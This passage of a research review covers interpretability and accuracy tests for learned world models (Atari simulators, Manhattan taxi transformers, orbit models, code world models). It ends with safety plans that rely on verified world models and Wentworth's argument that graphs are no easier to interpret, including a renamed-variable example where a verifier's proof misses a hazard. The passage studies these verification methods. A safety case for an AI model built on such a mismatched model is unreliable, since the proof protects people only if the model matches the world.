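Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model "faithful" if it meets this condition and its internal state also preserves the whole true state. In this report's terms, faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, because it compares the model with the environment. They score how well a model meets the condition with "latent rollout consistency", the R² between the model's predicted internal state after a number of steps and the encoding of what actually happened.

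TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned internal state, scored 97 percent on the cart after ten steps when it received the true positions and velocities. It scored 30 percent when it received pixels, although its agent could still solve the task. When the researchers removed the parts that predict rewards and choose actions, and planned with the learned transitions alone, performance on the cart and a pendulum dropped sharply. Those parts had been compensating for a poor model of the environment, so an agent's success does not prove that its world model is accurate.

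Velocity was a large part of the problem. Across the models tested, probe errors were 0 to 7 percent of a shuffled-value probe's error for positions and 3 to 22 percent for velocities. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is falling. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities at the start raised its consistency after ten steps from 30 to 81 percent.

Atari models have similar faults. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five world models, froze them, and let a separate Pong player act inside them. The ball could vanish in DreamerV3's rollouts, and the player's own paddle could vanish in DIAMOND's. The researchers also trained new players entirely inside the frozen models. DIAMOND's original agent beat the real game's opponent by an average of 19.7 points, but the player trained inside the frozen DIAMOND model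 lost by 9.6. Zhang's linear probes located the Pong ball in DIAMOND with an R² of 0.98. Each study trained its own copy of DIAMOND, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently score well on probes and still get the game's physics wrong.

The simulators may do worse on Breakout, which Yao and colleagues had planned to include. Their software found a ball in only 86 percent of DIAMOND's predicted frames and in none of the 1,992 frames from DreamerV3, so they replaced the game. They warn against reading this result as a general failure of either architecture.

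A person watching these rollouts can spot a missing ball immediately without a probe, but correcting the model is harder. Lu and colleagues marked the ball's pixels in the training frames and penalised errors there more heavily. Players trained inside the resulting DIAMOND models lost by an average of 1.0 point, compared with 9.6 for players trained inside models that used the same data without the extra penalty. STORM didn't improve, because its main fault was responding badly to the player's actions. The method also requires the fault to have a location on the screen, so it can't target an error in the rule for how the ball bounces.

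### Shared tools for probing and editing

Researchers have mostly written new software for each of these experiments, because IRIS, Dreamer and other models store their states in different forms. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, present WorldModelLens, a library that gives them a common interface. Every model has to supply four functions:

```
initial_state   →  an empty starting state
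encode          →  turn an observation into an internal state
transition      →  apply an action and advance the state
sample_z        →  draw the random part of the state
```

A researcher can then record the activations at any step of a rollout, change one, and replay everything after it. This would allow the test missing from Zhang's study, moving the ball in the activations and checking where the model predicts it will go next. The library has adapters for DreamerV3 and IRIS, but none is listed for DIAMOND. The same code could also test random directions on each model.

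Challagundla and colleagues describe the software as an alpha version and have so far demonstrated it only on I-JEPA, which predicts hidden parts of a still image and takes no actions. Their one finding came from comparing the image patches that I-JEPA's attention weights emphasised with those that an attribution method identified as mattering most to its predictions. In three of the four layers, the two rankings were no more alike than expected by chance. Zhang had mapped IRIS's attention and found heads that concentrate on different parts of the screen. Such a map shows where information could come from, but the I-JEPA result is a reason not to assume it shows what determines the prediction.

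### Training the rule to be right

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, build the consistency test into training. Their network learns an encoder and a function *f̂* that gives the rate at which each internal number changes. One step of a rollout is

$$\hat{z}_{t+\Delta t} = \hat{z}_t + \Delta t\,\hat{f}(\hat{z}_t, a_t)$$

Training rolls the model forward for up to 40 steps and penalises the distance between each predicted state and the encoding of the actual frame. A second loss term stops the encoder from giving every frame the same code, which would make prediction trivial.

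The two versions of world2vec had an average consistency of 96 and 98 percent after one second on three simulated machines seen through a camera, compared with 52 percent for DreamerV3 and 16 percent for TD-MPC2. Training on long rollouts accounted for much of the difference. For one version, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 20 raised consistency on the cart from 0 to 86 percent. World2vec has about 300,000 weights, compared with DreamerV3's 17 million, and it learns without rewards. A planner using the better version controlled a pendulum and a two-jointed arm well, but on the cart it scored 232 out of 1,000, while DreamerV3's agent scored 899.

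The cart also shows how consistency can mislead. After training with 40-step rollouts, one version of world2vec had a consistency of 89 percent on the cart, but a nonlinear probe could read the true state with an R² of only 0.39. The model predicted its own internal numbers well, but those numbers left out much of the true state. Probes and rollout tests detect different faults, so a model needs to pass both.

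None of this makes the rule readable, because *f̂* is still a neural network. In a separate experiment, Schmidt and colleagues replaced it with a sum of simple terms, such as products of two internal variables, and a penalty that pushes unneeded terms towards zero. They tried this on 71 chaotic systems and printed the equations for one, known as Sprott A. Its true rule is short:

```
dx/dt = y
dy/dt = -x + y*z
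dz/dt = 1 - y*y
```

This comes closer than any probe to turning a neural world model into something like a program. But Schmidt and colleagues took the ten systems with the best validation scores and chose as their example the one whose equations varied least between training runs. The experiment used no actions, and each observation was a set of 50 scrambled numbers instead of a picture.

The researchers also had to convert the equations to *x*, *y* and *z* before comparing them with the true ones. The network's internal variables are mixtures of these three, and in mixed variables the same five-term rule can need as many as 30 terms. The researchers fitted a conversion from the internal variables to the true state and dropped any coefficient below 0.1. Someone modelling an unknown system has no true state to fit to, and would have to interpret the equations in the mixed variables.

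## Taxi routes in Manhattan: testing a hidden world model from outside

Anyone who can run a model can test it from outside using only its outputs, whereas probes and edits require access to its activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested transformers trained on Manhattan taxi routes this way in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The transformers almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map that the researchers drew from the transformers' routes contained impossible roads. The researchers concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the real map. In 2026 another team looked inside one of these transformers and found a largely correct map.

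### Two tests on four crossings

Each training example gave a taxi's starting point and destination, followed by its turns as compass directions. The transformer learned to predict the next turn. Its input never included the intersection the taxi had reached, so any map had to form inside the network.

Suppose a town has four crossings and three two-way streets:

```
A --- B
      |
C --- D
```

A taxi at A or C can only go East. At B it can go West or South, and at D it can go West or North.

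The first test, sequence compression, compares two routes that end at the same place. A taxi that starts at A and goes East ends at B, and so does one that starts at D and goes North. From then on, the same turns are legal for both. If the model allows "South, West" after the first route but not after the second, it fails on this pair. (In Manhattan, the two routes also share a destination, because a route may end only there.)

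The second test, sequence distinction, compares routes that end at different places, such as A and C. East is the only legal next turn from either place, so a single turn can't be used to distinguish them, but "East, South" is legal only from A. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that such a distinguishing sequence exists for any two states that really differ.

The test gives two scores, recall and precision. Within four turns, two continuations separate A from C: "East, South" and "East, West, East, South". Suppose the model allows the first only from A but allows the second from both. It reproduces one of the two real differences, so its recall is 50 percent. If it also allows "East, East" only from A, although no such street exists, only one of the two differences it shows is real, so its precision is also 50 percent.

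Earlier studies had mostly checked whether a model's next move was legal. A program can do well on this test without using any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

### The scores and the impossible roads

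The real map has 4,580 crossings and 9,846 streets. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. Ninety-seven percent of the first transformer's routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Crossing found by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
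|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

In the compression test, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route in a pair and checked whether the model also allowed them after the other. A single failure gave the pair a score of zero. If each continuation had an independent 2 percent chance of failing, only 55 percent of pairs would pass. The random-walk model could therefore have scored 50 percent even if nearly all of its continuations were consistent.

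The result also depends on the probability threshold for counting a turn as allowed. Vafa and colleagues counted turns with a probability above 1 percent, so a turn at 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after the other is a failure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes an output test without such a threshold.

To draw the map, Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk model produce routes for 6,400 pairs of points. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added the real street wherever a turn was legal. Where a turn was impossible, it added whichever false street made the largest number of the following turns legal. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers.

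To test whether a few random errors could have caused this, the researchers took correct routes, changed turns at random at the model's error rate, and got a map much closer to the real one. But the network's internal record of the taxi's position could also jump to a different intersection. The next turns may then suit that intersection instead, and the algorithm would need a long false road to fit them in.

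The researchers also forced the taxis to take detours, always leaving a legal way to the destination. When they replaced 1 percent of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, it fell to 8 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when they replaced half of its turns with random legal ones. When they replaced three quarters, its routes were valid 74 percent of the time with random legal turns and 51 percent with the legal turns to which the model gave the lowest probability.

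Random data also helped in Othello. The Othello-GPT model trained on random games scored 98 percent on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored zero. Random play hid the tie-break in the chess variant, but in these two worlds it exposed the models to situations that skilled play avoids.

### A map inside the same transformer

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a direction in the random-walk model's activations for each crossing that indicates when the taxi is there. At the best layer, these directions identified 99.6 percent of crossings with at least 90 percent accuracy. This result alone adds little, since Vafa and colleagues' probe had already found the taxi's crossing 99 percent of the time.

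Beckmann and colleagues provide new evidence about streets. They inserted the direction for one crossing, gave the model a turn, and checked which crossing's direction grew most. The correct next crossing ranked first for 76.6 percent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. In a separate test, probes trained to predict the next crossing were right 89.2 percent of the time at crossings left out of their training. The model also uses its record of position. When the researchers changed that record to a crossing beside the destination, the model's next turn led from that crossing to the destination. This worked in at least one case for 99.3 percent of the crossings they could test.

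Beckmann and colleagues call the map "highly faithful". "Faithful" here means accurate, because they compare the map with Manhattan. "Highly" is somewhat too strong, since up to a quarter of the streets fail one test, but the map is far better than the tangled one drawn from the outputs.

They trace the impossible turns to the record of position. The directions for more than 4,500 crossings overlap because they share a small part of the activations. When the signal for the true crossing is weak, another crossing's signal can exceed it and make an illegal turn likely. The overlap is often harmless because crossings with the same legal turns have similar directions. Removing the interfering signals cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type of failure.

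The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. These situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of the routes used to draw the map. Forced detours also produce them by repeatedly sending the taxi the wrong way.

The compression test's name is misleading, because the failures came from the difficulty of the trip ahead, although the model had correctly recognised that both routes in a pair ended at the same place. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed, the activations showed the same, correct crossing after both routes. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 98 to 17 percent.

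This corrects the 2024 conclusion for the random-walk model, but not for the models trained on shortest routes, which did much worse on distinction and detours.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Newton's law of gravity explains orbits but also applies to problems unrelated to predicting a planet's next position. Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore asked what a model trained on orbits would do with a new task (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025).

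They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The transformer received the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones with an R² above 0.9999.

Their test, the "inductive bias probe", retrains copies of a model on small invented tasks. In the four-crossing town, we could assign each crossing a 0 or a 1 at random, train the model on a few routes to give the number of the crossing where each ends, and test it on other routes. A model that generalises by location would give the same answer for every route ending at B. For the orbits, the correct answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. After retraining, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

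To find the law behind its answers, Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one of the five samples of solar systems, the search returned a formula in which the distance sits inside a sine that is itself inside another sine. For a second sample it returned

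$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't contain the distance at all. All five formulas were different and all were wrong, whereas the same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true state.

These formulas do not show what the network computes, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, and these predictions came from a retrained copy. The comparison was also somewhat unequal. One of the three quantities in Newton's law is the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. This mass is hard to infer from the positions, because a small planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the retraining data. A transformer trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses also produced a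 wrong law, with the force proportional to *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the training setup. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise to the training inputs, and varied how many past positions the transformer could see. When it could see only two, a linear probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it could see 100, the probe's R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse.

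A planet's path is an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler found before Newton, so continuing the ellipse is a correct way to predict it. In these experiments it was also the more accurate way. A model that does this would fail a test for Newton's law even though its predictions follow a coherent rule. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the tester has to specify a world model in advance. Liu and colleagues' probes have the same limitation. They also show only that the force is present in the model, not that the model would apply it to a new task.

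Other researchers have tried to make a coherent state more likely to form by changing the training. A transformer can use its whole input at every step, so it doesn't have to condense the past into a compact state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a training task in which a small network must predict the transformer's next internal state from the current one and the next symbol. They report better results than ordinary training on tests of world modelling and planning.

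### Questions after free exploration

AutumnBench is a set of tests introduced in October 2025 in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. It scores only behaviour, so it can compare people, programs and networks. It has 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. A player first explores a world for as long as they like, with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. The player then does one of three tasks: completing a partly hidden picture (masked-frame prediction), identifying when a rule changed (change detection), or arranging part of the grid in a given way (planning). In change detection, late answers earn partial credit and early ones earn nothing.

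There are 129 problems, three for each world. Humans scored 90.2 percent, and the best of the first five language models tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 39.9 percent overall, with 44.2 percent on masked frames, 19.8 percent on change detection and 55.8 percent on planning. Newer models may well do better, given how much OPINE-World's code raised scores on the similar games of ARC-AGI-3.

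For each problem, the human figure is the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores, not the average, so on an all-or-nothing task it is 100 percent even if only a quarter of them succeed. The language models had one attempt at each problem. The planning scores need a baseline, because a program that acted at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps about 40 percent of the time.

Part of the gap comes from exploration, because a model can hardly answer questions about a rule it has never triggered. People triggered 92.5 percent of the worlds' rules while exploring, compared with 69 to 83 percent for the first five language models.

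A low score doesn't prove that a world model is wrong, either. A program that had each world's true code and used simple procedures to answer the questions still scored below the human figure on all three tasks. The score therefore depends on both how good the world model is and how well the player uses it, much as the taxi test results depended on both the map and the record of position.

### What a failed test tells a reader

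For someone trying to understand a model, the most useful result of these tests is a specific failure, such as a continuation that the model allows after only one of two routes. Such a failure shows that predictions of the model's output based on a street map will sometimes be wrong. Enough failures may also show where those predictions tend to be wrong, such as late in a long trip.

But a failed test doesn't show which part of the model is faulty. A missing street and a weak position signal can both produce the same illegal turn, but fixing the first takes more training routes along that street, while fixing the second takes more long trips. If a code world model gives the wrong winner for a game, a tester can read the scoring function. For the taxi model, finding the cause required working directly with the activations, which happened more than two years after the first tests.

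## Small worlds modelled as code, by a language model and by a neural network

Most studies of world models test one kind of model in an environment of their own, so their scores are hard to compare. In 2026, the developers of an open-source framework for code world models ran the same tests on a program, a language model and a neural network, using worlds small enough that they could check every prediction against the true rules.

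There were three such worlds, called orchard, sprint and triage. In sprint, four numbers describe the state of a software project: features still to build, features shipped, technical debt (shortcuts in the code that cause trouble later) and bugs. The team can ship a feature, fix bugs or clean up the code. Shipping adds debt, and then the following rule applies:

```python
bugs += debt // 4
```

The double slash divides and rounds down, so a debt of 3 adds no bugs and a debt of 8 adds two.

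Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model running on a laptop, read each world's rules in English and wrote a program to model that world. Given the same rules, the language model also predicted the next state itself at every step. The developers ran both the program and the language model through eight fixed sequences of 20 actions per world.

| World | Program: exact rollouts | Language model: exact rollouts | Language model: average step of first error |
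|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 11.2 |
| Sprint | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.4 |
| Triage | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.0 |

The 24 exact rollouts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only three programs. A program that has all the rules right will produce an exact rollout every time.

### Why errors accumulate

In a rollout, one wrong prediction gives the next step a false starting point. If a model has a chance *e* of making a mistake at each step, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a rollout is still exact after *t* steps is

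$$(1-e)^t$$

With *e* = 0.05 and *t* = 20, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A model that is right on 95 percent of steps would therefore get about 36 in 100 of these rollouts completely right. To get 95 in 100 completely right, it would need an error rate of about 0.25 percent per step.

Qwen2.5-7B got six of ten test cases from the sprint world wrong. At that rate, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row is about one in 90 million.

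The formula is only a rough guide for programs and networks, whose mistakes usually depend on the state. For example, the faulty vacuum program makes the same mistake every time the robot sucks at a clean floor in cell 1, but predicts everything correctly in any rollout where this never happens.

A rollout stays exact if the model has the right rules, whether the model is a program or a neural network. The three-unit vacuum network matches all 24 transitions, so its rollouts would stay exact forever. A program with a wrong rule can drift as far as any network. The developers instead argue that code eliminates accumulating error by its structure, because all of a program's mistakes are made when it is written.

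For a robot arm, exactness is too strict a standard, since every predicted position is slightly off. The question there is how fast the error grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account of the problem, describes this growth with a number *L*, the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If each step also adds an error of at most ε, the total after *H* steps is at most

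$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

An error of 1 millimetre per step can grow to 57 millimetres after 20 steps if *L* is 1.1, but to no more than 9 millimetres if *L* is 0.9. If *L* is 1, the errors add up to at most 20 millimetres.

Neural models can also learn to limit this growth in error. *SkyJEPA* (2026) reports that, for a four-rotor drone, a model that made its predictions in an internal state added less new error than the baseline at nearly every step. Planners help by carrying out only the first few actions of a plan before observing the real environment again.

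### The memorizer

The developers also trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 10,000 transitions from random play in the sprint world. They tested it on ten cases that together covered every branch of the rules, including one where the team tries to ship with nothing left to build and one where there is enough debt to cause bugs. A second set used values ten times as large.

They gave the same 10,000 transitions to a "memorizer", which learns no rules. It stores every transition, finds the one most similar to the new state and action, and predicts the same outcome.

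| Model | What it had to work from | Usual scale | Ten times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Rules in English | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Language model at each step | Rules in English | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Neural network | 10,000 transitions | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Memorizer | 10,000 transitions | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A network with twice the capacity did no better. Although the memorizer scored 3 out of 10, it got all eight of its 20-step rollouts exactly right. Those rollouts evidently stayed among states that random play had already visited, so the memorizer could look up the answers. Judged by these rollouts alone, it did as well as the program.

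These exact figures don't hold for memorizers in general. In a later comparison, with two worlds and five repetitions, the memorizer got every case right at the usual scale but only 77 percent of the rollouts. The result depends heavily on which cases and rollouts the tester picks. But one example is enough to show that a model can produce perfect rollouts without having the rules. A planner is likely to expose such a model, because it searches for states that ordinary play doesn't reach.

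Branch-covering tests require a tester who knows the branches of the true rules. If the tester works from the branches of a learned program instead, a rule that the program lacks has no branch to test, which was the problem with the missing tie-break. The developers also tried a check that doesn't require the true rules, comparing 30 programs with one another. Wherever a program disagreed with the majority, it was wrong, and the check caught every error. It would fail, however, if most of the programs misread the rules in the same way.

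### What the comparison supports

The language model wrote its program from rules stated in words, whereas the network had to infer the rules from transitions. To remove this advantage, the developers gave the language model 1,000 transitions from random play and no rules. Its programs were then right in 43 percent of test cases, and a network trained on the same data was right in 40 percent. At ten times the scale, the programs still scored 43 percent and the network scored zero.

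So with equal information, code was hardly better than the network on ordinary cases, and its advantage was in unfamiliar ones. A rule such as `debt // 4` applies to a debt of any size, whereas a network fitted to small numbers may not continue the pattern to larger ones.

The developers blame the programs' remaining errors on the data, because random play rarely builds up enough debt to reveal the rule about bugs. Two larger language models did no better. When the developers instead chose actions that would distinguish the possible rules, they could identify all five hidden rules after 11 transitions on average, while random play left two unresolved. This only partly supports their explanation, because the program that fitted the data best still contradicted about one in ten of the transitions used to write it, and a shortage of data can't explain those errors.

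The language models tested were small, which also limits the result. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) found that larger language models simulate grid worlds more accurately, and much larger ones have since done well in some text worlds. A model with a 1 percent error rate per step would get about 82 in 100 of the 20-step rollouts exactly right, so a score of 0 out of 24 is weak evidence about current models.

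Qwen2.5-7B's programs also became less accurate as the number of interacting rules in a world grew. They were right in every test case with four rules, in 53 percent with eight and in 15 percent with sixteen. OPINE-World's programs are about 1,000 lines long, which suggests that newer language models can handle far more.

The developers call their accepted programs "verified", which overstates their accuracy. In one test, a smaller language model tried eight times to write a program, with up to three rounds of repair each time. All eight programs passed the framework's checks, but on average they were right in only 65 percent of test cases.

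The developers built the framework, wrote the three worlds and designed the tests, so an independent replication would be more valuable than another experiment by the same team. They do report results that count against their approach, and they acknowledge that their small networks are no substitute for a system like DreamerV3.

Their planning test suggests that a poor world model can be worse than none. In the sprint world, a planner using the program scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules. With the language model it scored 0, below the 3.8 that random actions earned. Wrong predictions weren't the only cause, because the language model was so slow that the planner could look only two steps ahead instead of three, and the software treated unreadable replies as "no change".

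Three conclusions hold despite these objections. A program with the correct rules stays accurate over long rollouts and at unfamiliar scales. A network trained on a narrow range of states can fail completely outside it. Exact rollouts in familiar states don't show that a model has learned the rules. However, the experiments don't show that code is generally the better way to learn a world from observation.

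### Code for arms and blocks

*VisualPatchWorld* is a harder test of learning from observation because its programs have to predict continuous motion from recordings. Its four tasks are crossing between two rooms, reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, moving a cube with a robot gripper, and pushing a T-shaped block into place.

A language model proposes six programs with adjustable constants, such as the lengths of the arm's segments. Numerical fitting sets the constants, and the system keeps the program with the lowest rollout error on held-out recordings. The language model then revises that program using a report of the program's worst errors. For pushing the block, it can also call code for physical contact that it wrote earlier and that passed a set of physics tests.

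In the December 2026 version, planners using these programs succeeded 91.8 percent of the time when they could read the simulator's true state. With the simulator itself as the world model, they succeeded 96.2 percent of the time. The best of six earlier code methods averaged about 55 percent with the same language model, Qwen3.5, but the researchers had to rebuild those methods for the new setting and left out some parts, including WorldCoder's optimism condition. With two other language models, the new system averaged about 77 and 82 percent.

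The cube task inflates every average, because a program whose predictions ignored the robot's actions still led to success 69 percent of the time, not far below the new system's 81.5 percent.

To compare their programs with neural models, the researchers fitted and ran the programs from camera images alone. The main comparison was with LeWM, a network with 15 million weights. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained it to turn each image into 192 numbers and predict the next 192 from an action. The table shows the percentage of successful plans and also includes DINO-WM, which starts from a vision network that other researchers had already trained.

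| Task | Code, from images | LeWM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 94.8 | 87 | 100 |
| Two-jointed arm | 100.0 | 86 | 79 |
| Cube | 80.0 | 74 | 86 |
| T-shaped block | 75.6 | 96 | 74 |
| Average | 87.6 | 85.8 | 84.8 |

The averages are too close to show whether the code or the neural models did better overall, especially since the neural models' figures come from a chart in the LeWM paper rather than a new run. At least one neural model did better than the code on every task except the arm.

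The code also needed more help with the images than LeWM, which learns from images and actions without anyone naming the objects. For the code, the researchers built separate software for each task to find the objects, mostly by colour, and trained a small network to locate the cube and gripper in three dimensions. An earlier version of this software confused parts of the arm with its fingertip, and when it supplied the arm's position, the program that had succeeded every time succeeded only 55 percent of the time. A general-purpose vision-language model misplaced objects in the block task by 236 pixels on average, compared with 1.8 for the specialised software.

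### Rules that a reader can check

The programs for the arm calculate the fingertip's position by adding up its segments. For two segments, the calculation amounts to this:

```python
x = length1 * cos(shoulder) + length2 * cos(shoulder + elbow)
y = length1 * sin(shoulder) + length2 * sin(shoulder + elbow)
```

A reader can see from these lines that each segment starts where the last one ended, and can compare the fitted length with the true one, 0.12 metres. The lines don't show that the real elbow stops at about 165 degrees, a limit the recordings rarely reach. Programs that kept the elbow within this limit succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of attempts, while those that let it bend too far succeeded in 77 to 86 percent. The program with the lowest error on the held-back recordings was one that let the elbow bend too far.

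Success at the task doesn't prove that the rules are right either. In the two-room world, the researchers tested 48 candidate programs by pushing the agent against the wall. None of the programs modelled the wall, and in 43 of them the agent went straight through it. The programs chosen from these candidates still got the agent to its goal about 94 percent of the time. Someone who knows about the wall could see from the code that it is missing.

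Even a named constant in a program may not represent the quantity it is named after. In an early block-pushing experiment, three programs had the wrong rule for how the pushing disc responds to commands, and the fitting procedure compensated by distorting other constants. Friction fell as low as −0.13, which is physically impossible, and the block's mass shrank to 0.0003. The programs still succeeded 80 percent of the time on average.

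When the researchers supplied the correct rule for the disc, success fell to 52 percent, because the remaining rules had been compensating for the old rule's error. Replacing the contact rules as well raised success to 88 percent. Correcting one rule in a program can therefore have side effects even when the edit changes no other rule.

A reader can find such a fault because the computer runs the program exactly as written. If the code sets friction to −0.13, the planner's predictions depend on that number, and anyone who knows some physics can object to it. LeWM is better at pushing the block, with a 96 percent success rate, but it gives a reader nothing comparable to check. Using probes, Maes and colleagues could recover the block's position and angle from LeWM's 192 numbers, but not the rule for what happens when the disc touches the block. The memorizer contains no such rule, although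 anyone can read its 10,000 records one by one.

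## The objection that graphs and programs are no easier to understand, and the safety plans that depend on the answer

Some researchers want to use readable world models to show in advance that a powerful AI system won't cause serious harm. Their plans require people to check a model of some part of the real world. One prominent objection is that graphs and programs are no easier for people to check than neural networks.

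### Three plans that need a readable model

In a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed proving that an AI system is safe. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification. The proof is about the model, so it protects people only if the model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models by how people make and check them. From the weakest assurance to the strongest, the options are:

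- no explicit world model, with any knowledge of the world left inside the AI system
- a simulator trained as a black box
- a learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature
- causal models that human experts have audited in full, even if machine learning helped to produce them
- models with a formal proof that they follow from the fundamental laws of physics
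- no world model at all, because the proof covers every possible world

DIAMOND and DreamerV3 belong at the second level. The last two levels seem out of reach for systems like a hospital or a power grid, so in practice the plan depends on the fourth level and on what experts can catch in an audit.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, backed the idea with £59 million and made Dalrymple the programme's director. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple said the agency had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems for this work because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for those systems went to software for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann is now the programme's director, and Dalrymple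 is a technical adviser. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), published in May, makes cybersecurity the first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads a second plan at LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit. His "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and could block dangerous actions by other AI systems. In the original design, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a world model generates theories as causal graphs with few arrows, and a neural network called the "inference machine" uses them to answer questions. People should be able to read the theories, but the paper concedes that the more precise answers will generally remain uninterpretable. It compares this to a physicist who can explain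 how water flows but relies on intuition to judge its movement in daily life. So even if the design works, someone who has read the theories may not be able to predict the answers.

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They specify what the step that prepares training data must achieve, but don't give a complete algorithm for it. Experiments on the assumptions are still proposals, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero's *Research* page calls the system's predictions "transparent, auditable and verifiable", a stronger claim than either paper makes.

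The third and most ambitious plan, from Ruthenis (2025) in *Research Agenda*, is to build a world model with no agent attached, containing enough knowledge to solve problems that people can't yet solve, such as how to align a superintelligent AI. The model would be written in symbols, and reading it would be like working through a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. Neither the model nor an algorithm for producing it exists. In a later progress note, Ruthenis estimated a 50 percent chance of having the theory by the end of 2027.

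### The sprinkler and the sidewalk

All three plans assume that a graph or program is easier to understand than a network. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, had already argued that this is wrong. The example is a well-known causal graph from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, shown here with and without its labels:

```
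season           →  sprinkler, rain        X1      →  X2, X3
sprinkler, rain  →  wet sidewalk           X2, X3  →  X4
wet sidewalk     →  slippery sidewalk      X4      →  X5
```

The argument has four steps.

1. The graph on the left seems clear because of its labels, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects productivity.
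2. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world.
3. Nothing inside the graph makes that connection. To find out whether a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees, someone has to investigate it just as they would investigate a neuron.
4. A learned graph therefore has the same problem as a learned network.

Wentworth adds that we may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because at least nobody looks at one and thinks they understand it.

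The vacuum program from the first section is a good test of this argument, because it is easy to strip of its names:

```python
def f(a, b, c, u):
    r = 0
    if u == "K":
        a = 1
    elif u == "L":
        a = 2
    elif u == "M":
        if a == 1 and not b:
            b, r = True, 1
        elif a == 2 and not c:
            c, r = True, 1
    return a, b, c, r
```

A patient reader can still work out all 24 outputs and would notice a missing "and not". But the reader can't tell that the program is about cleaning. Nothing in the program shows whether `b` stands for the left cell or the right one, because swapping `b` with `c`, 1 with 2 and K with L gives the same program, apart from the order in which it lists things.

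This ambiguity doesn't matter to the planner, but it matters a great deal to anyone writing a specification. Suppose a baby is asleep in cell 2, so the specification forbids the robot to enter it, and every name in the model has been exchanged in this way. The model's predictions are still perfect, and the verifier proves that the robot's position will never be 2. But the model uses "2" for a different cell, so the robot avoids that cell and stays with the baby.

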